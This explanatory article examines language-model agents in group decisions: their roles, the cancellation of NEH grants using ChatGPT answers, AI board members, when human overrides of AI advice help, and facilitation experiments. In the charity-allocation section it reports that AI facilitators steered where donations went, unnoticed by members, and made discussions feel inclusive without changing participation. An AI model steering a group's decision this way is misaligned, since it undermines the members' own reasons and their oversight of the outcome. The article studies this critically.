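# Language-model agents in group decisions: delegated judgement and how to oversee it

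## What language models do in a group's decision

A group decision is a choice that binds a group and that its members reach through discussion, a vote or both. Juries, hiring committees, company boards and citizens' panels all make such decisions. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now take part in some of them. A model may keep the discussion on topic, draft the position that the group will endorse, recommend an option or cast a vote.

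Any group making a decision needs a way to turn several opinions into one result. Social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures, calls this the aggregation rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it as a function that assigns a result to each combination of votes. Majority rule is the familiar example. Another is "dictatorship", which in the technical sense means that the result always matches the vote of one person fixed in advance.

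### Questions of fact and questions of preference

Some questions, such as whether a defendant committed a crime or whether a technology is safe, have an answer that does not depend on how the group decides. A procedure for such questions is good to the extent that it finds that answer. For other questions, such as which of two charities matters more, the answer depends entirely on what the members, or the people they represent, care about, and a good procedure treats their views fairly.

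What researchers can measure depends on whether the group's decision has a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three chose among candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten attributes, of which four were shown to every member and two more to each member alone. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so the researchers could mark a group right or wrong. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. There was no correct division, and the main measure was how far the members came to agree.

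The value of handing judgement to a model depends on whether the question is one of fact or preference. On a question of fact, a committee can test the model on past cases with known answers and count its errors. If the model errs less often than the members do, following it will make the group right more often. On a question of preference, the standard is how the members themselves weigh the options. A model can predict this, but the group can check the prediction only by asking the members, which is the work it hoped to save.

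Most real decisions mix questions of fact and questions of preference. Even the hiring task involved a preference, because the researchers had to stipulate that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. A real department would have argued about whether publications matter more than teaching before counting anything. MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social ventures, suggests dividing grant-making along similar lines, with a model screening applications on objective criteria and people judging matters such as potential impact and organisational capacity. But whether an organisation can deliver what it promises is also a question of fact. The answer may take years to emerge, so a funder has few known answers on which to test a model.

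### How a model follows a meeting

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over several steps, such as following a discussion, sending messages or casting a vote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually build an agent by connecting a model to tools such as a memory and a web browser, and a user gives it a goal in ordinary language. The tools and the connecting code are called scaffolding. An agent's autonomy, meaning how much it does without human involvement, is a matter of degree and is separate from how well it performs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, points out that most agents are not fully autonomous.

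Córdova and colleagues built an agent for their hiring groups that decides when to intervene in the chat. Every ten seconds, a program checks for new messages. If it finds one, it sends the conversation to OpenAI's GPT-5 model and asks it to score three possible interventions from 0 to 100 by how much each would help. These are a summary of the discussion so far, a nudge to a member who has gone quiet, and a devil's-advocate message, which puts forward an alternative when the group seems to be agreeing too fast. If the highest score is above 70, the program calls GPT-5 again to write that message; otherwise the agent stays silent. Before posting, the program checks the chat again. If somebody has written in the meantime, it discards the draft and starts over.

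The number 70 determines how often the model interrupts. The researchers chose it from the wording of their scoring guide, then ran pilot conversations to make sure that the agent didn't interrupt productive exchanges or ignore silent members. Someone makes a choice like this in every such system, and group members seldom know about it.

Commercial products work in similar ways. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a shared assistant for workplace chat. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*, the assistant processes every message in a channel to decide whether to contribute unprompted, and in most channels, on most messages, it posts nothing. The company grades these choices against a rubric that covers how useful the comment is, how confident the model is in it and whether a person is better placed to reply. For meetings, Rustemeyer (2025), a product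 manager at Microsoft, announced an agent called Facilitator that tracks topics and time and takes notes that all participants can edit. Microsoft now says Facilitator can also capture unplanned discussions by phone. A committee may therefore already have a model in its chat or meetings before anyone proposes using one for a decision.

### Five roles

*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on decisions made with language models and sorts the uses into 17 recurring patterns, including "second opinion", "minority opinion" and "consensus generator". Many of these patterns involve one person working with one model. Five roles cover most of what a group member is likely to encounter.

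A facilitator guides how a group discusses its options without recommending one. It may summarize the discussion or draw in a member who has said little. The hiring agent is a facilitator, although its devil's-advocate messages come close to recommending an option because they name a candidate. Its designers did not give it the candidates' ratings, so it could not identify the correct candidate.

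A model acting as a mediator uses the members' views to draft a statement meant to express the group's common position. The members can then accept, amend or reject the draft.

An adviser recommends an option and leaves the choice to the group's members. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes this role as one in which the AI proposes and the human decides.

A digital representative speaks or votes for one particular person. The term appears in the title of *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025). Zhu and colleagues studied a similar agent they call a delegate, which acts for one player in a bargaining game while the player watches.

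In a panel of models, several models, or several runs of one model, each give an answer, and a rule or another model combines the answers into one verdict. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), for instance, a "representative agent" receives the other agents' answers and is told to form one final conclusion from them. When such a panel decides in place of a group, the group's members may never discuss the individual cases.

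The same model can fill any of these roles. Zhu and colleagues gave players one model as an adviser, as a delegate and as a "coach" that comments on a player's own proposal, and varied only who moved first and who made the final decision. Researchers were already building software for group decisions in the 1980s. These "group decision support systems" used fixed rules to structure a meeting's communication, whereas the newer agents join the conversation and adapt what they write to what people have just said.

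### Judgement that changes hands without a vote

Delegated judgement is an assessment that a model makes for a group's members, who would otherwise make it themselves, whether or not they sign the result. Suppose a panel receives a ranked list from a model and approves it without opening any of the applications. The minutes will record a unanimous vote, but the model's list alone decided the outcome. This is very like what social choice theorists call a dictatorship, though nobody on the panel proposed or voted for that arrangement.

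Something close to this happened in the United States in spring 2025, when the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. In the federal court ruling on the cancellations, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and testimony. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up that year, searched the agency's grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They worked from short descriptions in a spreadsheet without opening the applications. For grants that NEH staff had marked as not applicable, one of them, Justin Fox, asked ChatGPT the same question about each description: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under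 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI for the model and testified that he was unsure how it interpreted the term.

The model answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a plan to digitise books with movable flaps. Its answers went into the final spreadsheet as the "DEI rationale" for each grant. The agency's acting chair received the spreadsheet without learning that a model had written the rationales. The termination notices went out under the chair's name, which DOGE staff had typed in.

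McMahon found that the two staff members, not the model, decided to cancel the grants, drawing also on keyword searches and ratings by the agency's employees, and that they rejected the acting chair's plea to spare some projects. They delegated to ChatGPT only the assessment of whether a project concerned DEI, and with it the stated reason for listing the project. But for each grant that went through this step, no person made that assessment, which was the one that required some knowledge of the project.

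Trusting someone else's reading is not the fault here, since the agency's chairs had also relied on assessments made by others. According to a former acting chair, they had accepted their advisory council's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time because they trusted the peer review behind them. In their case, though, panels of reviewers had evaluated the proposals, and the law specified who had to advise whom before the chair could approve a grant.

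An open handover can also be quite limited. In 2021 the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish funder, began a pilot in which three algorithms assessed each research proposal. According to Impact Europe, a network of funders and investors, a proposal went to two human reviewers for possible rejection only if all three algorithms flagged it as weak, and a doubt from either reviewer was enough to send it back. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, both of the foundation, report that it now uses an algorithm in this way as a regular step before peer review. The funder knows which assessment it has delegated and has named the people who can reverse it. Like any scheme of human oversight, it also has to consider how much those people read before they confirm a flag.

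### What people worry about

Group members may rely too much on the model. They may accept its advice when it is wrong, sometimes over their own correct first judgement, or stop paying attention because the model seems to be doing the work. Córdova and colleagues list both among the risks a designer has to avoid.

Another is that nobody can see how the model combined the opinions. Anyone can recount a show of hands, but there is nothing to recount in a summary that a model has composed from five people's remarks, and members may not notice a slant in it. In the charity experiment, facilitators moved the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points while the measured level of agreement did not change. Outsiders find it even harder to see how a decision was made. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which set out the selection criteria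 or mentioned ChatGPT. About 3,700 more followed after the court ordered a fuller search.

The remaining worry is that nobody answers for the result. Members can blame the model, and the company that supplied it can blame the members. Judge McMahon rejected this excuse from a government, writing, "The government cannot escape liability for DOGE's work by scapegoating ChatGPT" (quoted in the Miami Herald). It is less clear whether five volunteers who approved a list in good faith should be held responsible.

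### A city panel with 200 applications

Grant-making is a useful setting for examining these questions because funders already face strong pressure to use models. *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports an analysis showing that applications to 12 research funders around the world rose by an average of 57 percent between 2022 and 2025, and links the rise to applicants' use of AI. Reviewers are often reluctant to take on the work, and at least one funder uses language models to lighten it (Thelwall, 2026).

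A hypothetical city has a fund for community projects and 200 applications, more than the money will cover. A panel of five members must choose which to fund. If every member reads every application, they will do 1,000 readings in total. The panel must settle questions of fact: whether each applicant is eligible, whether the budget adds up, and whether the project meets the published criteria. It must also settle questions of preference, such as whether a youth orchestra matters more than repairs to a community kitchen, or whether many small grants are better than a few large ones. A supplier offers the panel a model in any of the five roles.

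| Role | What the model would do | What the five members would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Follow the panel's discussion, sum it up and draw in quiet members | Read the applications, argue and vote |
| Mediator | Draft a statement of funding priorities from the members' written views | Accept, amend or reject the draft, then choose the projects |
| Adviser | Rank all 200 applications and give reasons | Decide how far to follow the ranking |
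| Digital representative | Speak and vote for a member who cannot attend | Four vote in person; the absent member gives instructions beforehand |
| Panel of models | Score every application several times and turn the scores into a list of winners | Settle the criteria and the aggregation rule beforehand, and reverse the result if the city lets them |

The order of the table is only a rough guide to how much judgement the group delegates. If the panel votes by simple majority and nobody abstains, a digital representative changes the outcome on an application only when the other four members split two against two. But if the panel approves an adviser's ranking without reading it, that ranking decides all 200 applications.

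## Deciding how much judgement to hand over

Before a group picks a product, it has to decide whether to use a language model, in which role, and for which decisions. Many groups skip this step because members start using a model on their own. Company boards are the best-documented case because several organisations surveyed directors in 2026.

### What company boards do

*Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reports that 82 percent of 104 directors of US public companies had used generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) for board work in the previous six months, up from 66 percent in September 2025. About 30 percent had used it to summarise board papers. But 54 percent said their company gave directors no guidance on AI, and only 6 percent reported a formal policy for the board. OnBoard (2026) surveyed 531 people who sit on boards or work for them, and found that 92 percent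 of directors used AI and 60 percent sat on boards with no formal policy. Diligent, which published Nolen's article, and OnBoard both sell software to boards, so they gain if boards worry about unapproved tools.

PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* gives a much lower figure, with 40 percent of directors using AI in their oversight role, up from 35 percent a year earlier. The wording may explain part of the gap, since a director who has ChatGPT condense a long paper might call that board work but not oversight.

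The people who organise board meetings often don't know whether directors are using AI. For *Board use of AI* (2026), Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed mainly corporate secretaries and company lawyers. Among those at public companies, 71 percent were unsure whether directors had used AI for any meeting-related activity in the past six months. Fifty-one percent had no policy on directors' use of AI, and only 8 percent had set any expectation that a person would review or check what the AI produced.

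Summarising involves judging which facts matter. If five directors read the same model's summary, all five may miss a risk that it leaves out, and a chair who doesn't know that directors are using summaries has no reason to ask what they left out. A written policy at least brings the practice into the open. OnBoard found that 88 percent of respondents on boards with an enforced policy rated their board's effectiveness highly, compared with 55 percent on boards with none. This is weak evidence that such policies make boards more effective, because members were rating their own boards and, as OnBoard concedes, the boards with enforced policies tended to be larger and better resourced.

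Some boards use models for more than summaries. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, describes a chief executive who has a model play an activist investor, and a director who asks one to argue against every proposed acquisition. In these cases, the directors still make the decision. Some boards have also reportedly used a model to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. If the directors are evenly split and agree to follow the model, its advice serves as a casting vote.

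### AI systems with a board seat

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm, appointed an algorithm to its board with full voting power on investments. Shekshnia and Yakubovich (2025), in *How forward-thinking boards are using AI*, judge that it served as a faster data analyst, producing recommendations for the human directors to weigh. It was therefore an adviser in the terms used here, despite its seat on the board.

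The best-documented recent case is SKAI, on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced it as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. It joined its first meeting in October 2025, whose agenda covered the fund's nine-month results, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The fund's chief executive said it "voted on all the items", Birchall reports.

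Later documents describe the seat more modestly. Samruk-Kazyna's own list, *Board of Directors*, shows eight members including SKAI, but people hold all four independent seats. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft listing document for the national railway company, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis". If SKAI's vote counts like any other, it can still turn a four-to-three majority among the seven people on the board into a tie.

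The legality of the vote is doubtful. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakh company law allows only natural persons, meaning human beings, to serve as directors. The fund replied that a special law lets its shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov answers that this provision doesn't determine who is eligible to be a director. Kazakh law also forbids directors to delegate their functions, yet someone has to upload SKAI's papers, configure its part in the meeting and sign its ballot when the board votes in writing. Whoever does this work has some influence over the vote. According to Birchall, the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law.

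The pilot's future is uncertain for other reasons. Smolina reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (2026) that Kazakhstan's president ordered an overhaul of the fund on 1 December 2026, after its chief executive was detained in a corruption investigation.

International Holding Company, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi, was more cautious and made a system called Aiden Insight an observer on its board. The system follows live discussions and offers analysis. An observer can influence a decision but doesn't count towards the majority, so the board gets the advice without having to decide whether software can be a director.

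### The case for handing judgement over

On some questions of fact, AI systems now outperform trained people by a wide margin. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports a study, published in *Science*, in which the AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent, compared with 47 percent for the physicians.

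The cases were simulated, and in practice a generalist would refer many of the hardest patients to a specialist. Still, a committee that found a gap this large on its own past cases would need a good reason to prefer its members' judgement.

Lack of time is another argument for handing over judgement. Directors serve part-time and depend on management for most of what they know. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that models can reduce this dependence by letting directors analyse the business for themselves. Courts and investors may then come to expect such analysis. The city panel with its 200 applications is just as short of time.

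When an AI is more accurate than the person consulting it, the two together usually do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reviews research on this in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching, including a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone.

Researchers first worried that pilots and radiologists would follow faulty advice from automated systems. As the systems improved, rejecting good advice became the more serious mistake. In-Mind suggests that people reject good advice because they want to contribute something, underestimate the AI's accuracy and trust human judgement more.

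Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in *Beyond AI advice*, using more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they mostly stuck with their first judgement. They switched to the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. These were individuals working on separate cases, so the figures don't show how a committee would behave after a discussion.

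### When an override helps

An override is a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Whether overrides help depends only on the cases where the model and the people disagree.

Suppose a panel and a model judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The model is right on 85 and the panel on 75, and they disagree on 20. Exactly one of them is right in each of those 20 cases, the model in 15 and the panel in 5. They agree on the other 80, and are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10.

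The panel gets its own score of 75 if it overrides the model in every disagreement, and the model's score of 85 if it never does. Each correct override adds one right answer and each mistaken one removes one. With *k* overrides, of which a share *p* are right, the score is 85 + *k*(2*p* − 1), so overrides raise the score only if more than half of them are right.

| What happens in the 20 disagreements | Right answers out of 100 |
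|---|---|
| The panel always overrides | 75 |
| The panel overrides as often as the people in Berger and colleagues' data | about 79 |
| The panel overrides 8 times, picking cases at random | 81, on average |
| A second person breaks each tie, at the rates Berger and colleagues found | about 83 |
| The panel never overrides | 85 |
| The panel overrides 8 times and is right in 5 | 87 |
| The panel overrides only when the model is wrong | 90 |

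To reach 87, the panel has to catch all five of the model's mistakes among the disagreements while wrongly reversing only three good answers. Besides being right 75 percent of the time overall, the panel has to know when to trust its own answer over the model's, because it is right in only a quarter of the disagreements. Even perfect overrides would yield only 90 correct answers, because nobody notices the ten cases where both are wrong.

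The rule of one half assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose the panel thinks it three times as bad to reject a good application as to send a weak one to the next round. It is then worthwhile for the panel to override one of the model's rejections if the panel is right more than one time in four. A funder can therefore sensibly let a single reviewer's doubt send a rejected application to the next round, as the "la Caixa" Foundation did in its pilot, even if most of those doubts are mistaken.

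Berger and colleagues propose having one person and the AI assess a case separately. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. No one has to judge the AI's advice. The researchers tested this procedure by recombining answers that people had already given. In all ten datasets, it beat the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with an average gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The second person sided with a correct AI in 71 percent of disagreements, twice the rate at which people changed their own minds.

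The procedure does about 12 points worse than the usual arrangement when the AI is wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. It also takes extra work, since 22 to 49 percent of cases needed a second person. Settling a yes-or-no question such as eligibility for the city's 200 applications would take 244 to 298 human readings, far fewer than 1,000.

### The case against

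Accuracy does not help with questions of preference. Jørgensen expects AI to outperform people at structured analysis, but argues that boards also face questions of ethics and competing interests, which call for judgement rather than computation. Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) raises the concern that if AI agents alone conducted political deliberation, people would lose some of their power to shape their society, along with the benefits of talking to each other.

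A group can keep the value questions and hand over the factual ones. Members decide what matters and how much, and the model checks each application against those priorities. This works well for budgets and eligibility rules, but a score can easily mix facts and values. If a model gives a youth orchestra seven out of ten for "community impact" and a kitchen repair six, those scores include a judgement about how much music lessons matter compared with hot meals. The group would do better to ask the model how many people each project is likely to reach, then weigh the projects itself.

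Another objection is that people affected by a decision are owed an explanation from someone who can stand behind it. A rejected applicant should be able to ask why, dispute the answer and perhaps change somebody's mind. A model can write a fluent explanation, but it may not match how the model reached its answer. Chappidi and colleagues found that many of the papers they reviewed that used models as explainers didn't evaluate or discuss this possible mismatch.

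Human panels aren't always better. Members may vote on instinct and leave a secretary to write the reasons, and a model that applies published criteria could give every applicant a fuller answer than an overworked panel would. But a narrower version of the objection still holds. Somebody has to check the model's reasons against the application before adopting them, and nobody did this for the humanities grants.

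The last objection is that skill fades with disuse. Berger and colleagues describe a paradox in which people keep the final say while losing the ability to use it well. A group can slow this loss by having members judge some cases before they see any advice, as they do in the tie-breaking procedure. But a panel that hands over a whole task gets no practice at it, and new members may never learn it.

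### Matching the role to the task

Chappidi and colleagues identified 17 patterns, which they call archetypes, that offer finer choices than the five broad roles. A "criteria applicator" checks a case against a fixed list, which suits eligibility rules. A "counterargument" model generates arguments for the next-best option, usually after people have registered a first decision. A "decision scaffolder" breaks a decision into steps but need not make it. In the studies reviewed, users of scaffolders reported that their decisions were better informed but took more mental effort.

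Withholding the model's answer and giving people only hints can lead them to ignore its advice. Chappidi and colleagues cite an experiment in which the extra effort of working out the answer led a disproportionate number of people to discard the advice completely.

For a "second opinion", the group has to decide whether to show the model the members' view first. A model that sees their view may lean towards it, and the members will then mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. Chappidi and colleagues also tried different archetypes on real clinical cases and found that the choice could change the model's output. A group should therefore test a model in the role it will actually have, since a model that scores well as a criteria applicator may not give good second opinions.

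### Criteria for the choice

**Can anyone check the answer?** If so, the group can test the model on past cases, though only the cases where they disagree show which is better. In the example above, the model did better than the group in 15 of 20 disagreements. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. With 40 past cases and a 6–2 split in the disagreements, the figure would be about 29 percent, which is too weak a basis for handing over any judgement.

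The answers also have to come from a source other than the panel's past decisions, or the panel will be right by definition. This is especially hard for funders because they seldom learn how rejected projects would have turned out.

**Can the group reverse a mistake?** An applicant wrongly marked ineligible can appeal if the city sends out the result before it commits the money. Once the money is committed, the city may only be able to apologise. Even if the rules allow an appeal, the applicant can't make one unless someone tells them what happened.

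**How much harm does a mistake do, and to whom?** The model's overall accuracy can hide errors that mostly affect one kind of applicant, such as small groups that write poor English. If one type of error is much worse than the other, the group should set its override rule to guard more against the worse one.

**Could the members do the task unaided?** Members who could do the task themselves can check the model and take over when it fails, but otherwise their overrides are mostly guesses. In one of Berger and colleagues' comparisons, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with 51 percent accuracy, barely better than chance, and the results were worse when a second person broke ties than when people received the AI's advice with an explanation. A panel that can't do the task itself needs outside experts or strong evidence that the model works.

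For the city panel, these criteria lead to different arrangements for different parts of the same application:

| Question | Checkable? | Reversible? | Could members do it unaided? | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant eligible? | Yes, against the rules | Yes, with an appeal before awards | Yes | The model and one member judge separately; a second member breaks ties |
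| Does the budget add up? | Yes | Yes, before the contract | Yes, slowly | The model checks every budget; a member checks the flagged ones and a sample of the rest |
| Will the project deliver? | Only years later, and only if funded | Hardly, once the money is spent | Partly | Members score first, then see the model's second opinion |
| Orchestra or kitchen? | No | Hardly, once the money is spent | Yes | Members discuss and vote; a model may help run the discussion |

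## Using a model to run the discussion

Only the panel's members can decide whether the orchestra matters more than the kitchen, but a facilitator can help them discuss it. The argument for having one is based on an old finding in psychology that groups often fail to use what their members know.

### Why groups miss what their members know

Psychologists study this failure with the hidden profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Each group member receives some facts that everyone has and some that few or no others have. The experimenter distributes the facts so that the best option looks worse than another option to most or all members until they combine what they know.

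The hiring task designed by Córdova and colleagues is a small example. The table counts each candidate's "exceptional" ratings.

| Ratings in view | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four that everyone has | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Everything member 1 has | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Everything member 2 has | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Everything member 3 has | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A is the best, but a vote before the discussion would split three ways, and a discussion limited to what every member already knows would favour C. Member 2 can see that A is ahead only after hearing about A's mentoring and teaching from member 1 and A's collaborations from member 3. If any one of these isn't mentioned, B still looks at least as good as A to member 2.

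Part of the problem is probability. Suppose each member of a three-person group has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know then has about a 66 percent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer and discount facts that count against it. Quiet members may never mention what they know, long lists of attributes are hard to keep track of, and groups that agree early stop looking for more information.

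### A facilitator for a hiring committee

Córdova and colleagues gave their facilitator one remedy for each of the last three problems: a nudge for quiet members, a summary for overload and a devil's-advocate message for early agreement. GPT-5 scores each problem from 0 to 100 after new messages, and if the highest score is above 70, a second call to GPT-5 writes the intervention.

Under the scoring instructions, a summary scores higher when members discuss several topics at once or repeat themselves. A nudge scores higher when someone has been silent for the last eight to ten lines, or has praised a candidate without naming an attribute. The devil's advocate scores higher when all three members agree quickly and nobody objects. Any intervention scores lower when the discussion has just begun, or when the same intervention appeared in roughly the last five messages.

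Suppose member 3 proposes C, citing C's conference record and editorial work, and the others agree because they have the same two ratings. The first call might score a summary at 40, a nudge at 60 and a devil's-advocate message at 85. The second call then writes the devil's-advocate message in at most 75 words, naming C as the current favourite and arguing for another candidate. This call doesn't have the candidates' ratings, so it can use only what members have said. If nobody has mentioned A's teaching, the message can't mention it, but it may prompt member 1 to look at the information sheet again.

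The researchers randomly assigned 138 groups of three to one of three conditions: no facilitator, a shared facilitator that wrote to the whole group, or private facilitators that wrote to each member separately. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) chose A. With each kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (56.5 percent) did. Because there were so few groups, the true gain could plausibly be from about 7 to 41 percentage points.

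A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, and facilitated groups were more likely to vote unanimously, whether for A or for a wrong candidate. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report imply that 23 of the 46 groups without a facilitator voted unanimously, compared with 37 groups with private facilitators and 38 with a shared one. A similar share of the unanimous groups chose A in each condition (65, 70 and 68 percent). Unanimous votes for a wrong candidate also rose, from 8 groups without a facilitator to 11 with private facilitators and 12 with a shared one.

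Most of the measured gain therefore came from more groups reaching agreement, and the groups that agreed were about as likely to be right as before. This is still useful to a committee that can't appoint anyone without a unanimous vote. A committee that decides by majority may gain much less, and it may lose a warning, because the chair can see from a split vote that something is unresolved.

The evidence on information sharing is weaker. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about A, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, and their difference from groups without a facilitator could easily be chance. In 18 of the groups without a facilitator, at least two members ended the discussion with enough information to see that A was best. This was true of only 13 groups with private facilitators,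 yet groups with private facilitators chose A far more often.

Participants preferred the shared facilitator on seven of eight survey questions. Some who had private facilitators disliked that each member got different messages. Since the two versions did equally well on accuracy, a committee has good reason to choose the one whose messages everyone can read.

The task was also unusually favourable to a facilitator. The shared facilitator's instructions listed the categories of information each member held, so it could ask the right person about teaching. A chair seldom knows who has the missing fact, but the city panel could create the same conditions by giving each of its five members 40 applications to read and telling the model who read what. Other features are harder to reproduce. The members were strangers who typed for about eight minutes, the task had one correct answer, and everyone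 earned a bonus if the whole group voted for it. The experiment didn't include a trained human facilitator, so it can't show whether a model does the job as well as a person would.

### More facts but no better decisions

An earlier and larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), found no improvement in decisions. It recruited 1,475 people for 281 groups and asked each group to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The best city scored 6 and the others 2 and 0, counting each favourable fact as plus one and each unfavourable fact as minus one. But each of the five members received only a selection of the facts, in which the second-best city scored highest.

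Groups had ten minutes. Some had no help, some saw a reminder to share what they knew, some had a sixth participant as facilitator, and the rest had OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

The model got people to share more. Groups with the model mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unaided groups. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of groups with the model, compared with 39 percent of unaided groups. One likely reason is that the model called on people by name. It addressed a particular member in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for human facilitators. Participants rated the model better than human facilitators at drawing out and combining information, but also more distracting.

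The best city won in 23 percent of groups with the model and 31 percent of groups with no help. That difference could be due to chance. A rough 95 percent interval for the model's effect runs from 23 points worse to 6 points better, so a gain as large as the one in the hiring study is unlikely here.

Alsobay and colleagues also calculated which city each group would have chosen if it had added up the pros and cons its members mentioned. The best city would have won in 63 percent of the groups with the model and 60 percent of the unaided groups. Most groups had shared enough evidence in the chat to identify the best city, but more than half of those groups still chose another. Facts about the city that everyone had favoured at the start carried nearly twice as much weight as facts about the best one. A group with this problem needs more help weighing facts than finding them. Listing the pros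 and cons together and counting them before the vote might help more than another reminder to share information.

Several differences could explain why the hiring groups improved and the city groups didn't. In the hiring task, one of the three members started out favouring the right candidate and could argue for that choice. In the city task, all five started out favouring the same wrong city. The hiring facilitator used a newer model, chose when to speak and challenged early agreement. The city facilitator, GPT-4o, spoke on a timer and had instructions to hear from everyone and keep a tally of pros and cons. The hiring groups could also earn a bonus for a correct choice, while the city groups received a flat fee.

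The measure of success may matter as much as any of these. In the city study, Alsobay and colleagues counted a group's choice as whatever the majority of its members reported. If a facilitator mainly helps a divided group to agree, that would count as greater accuracy in the hiring study but would mostly not show up in the city study's results. The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so their results can't show which difference was decisive.

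### Steering a group that already agrees

In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, all members had the same information about the charities, and the question was one of preference.

The 879 participants worked in groups of three and held three five-minute discussions, each about a different set of three charities. In the main comparison, 225 groups had one discussion with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons. Both facilitators used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025.

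Neither version made groups agree significantly more. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose during the discussion by an average of 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 points with the summariser and 7.1 points with the problem-spotter. There was little room for improvement, because the typical group without a facilitator already reached 100. The result is therefore weak evidence about groups that are seriously divided.

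Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and those who cared most about the outcome were the least likely to choose a discussion without one. Many said a facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, but there was no sign of this in the chat logs. The number of messages varied about as much between members with a facilitator as without one, and a group's members posted 14 messages in total with a facilitator and 15 without. Participants' ratings of whether they had felt heard, given right after each discussion, were no higher either, averaging 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version.

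A message that thanks one member for a view and invites another to respond can make a discussion feel fairer without changing who talks. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". Counting messages is a crude test, though, because a member who speaks no more than before may still have more influence if a summary repeats their point. The experiment didn't measure that influence.

Steering is a shift in a group's decision that comes from the model and not from the members' own reasons. The facilitators changed where the money went. Compared with discussions that had no facilitator, the share going to the Global Fund for Women fell by 5.5 percentage points with the problem-spotter and 3.8 points with the summariser. In a $1 million fund, a 5.5-point shift would move $55,000.

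The researchers suggest that the facilitators turned unusual proposals into anchors, which are numbers that pull later judgements towards them because people have them in mind. One transcript shows how this might happen. A member suggested giving 40 percent to each of two animal charities and 20 percent to a charity for orphans. Another had split everything between the animal charities but was happy to change. The facilitator, running on Gemini with only a minimal prompt, repeated both splits and pointed out that the second might leave the orphans' charity with nothing. The first member then said that 50–50 would be fine too. The facilitator asked whether everyone would be comfortable with 50, 50 and 0, which turned one person's tentative preference into the proposal that the others had to argue against. The first member agreed seven seconds later.

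Parisi and colleagues describe the steering result as exploratory because they designed the experiment, including its size, to measure agreement. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons, and about one of these would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance alone. The shifts for the Global Fund for Women passed a much stricter 0.1 percent test, so chance is a less likely explanation for them.

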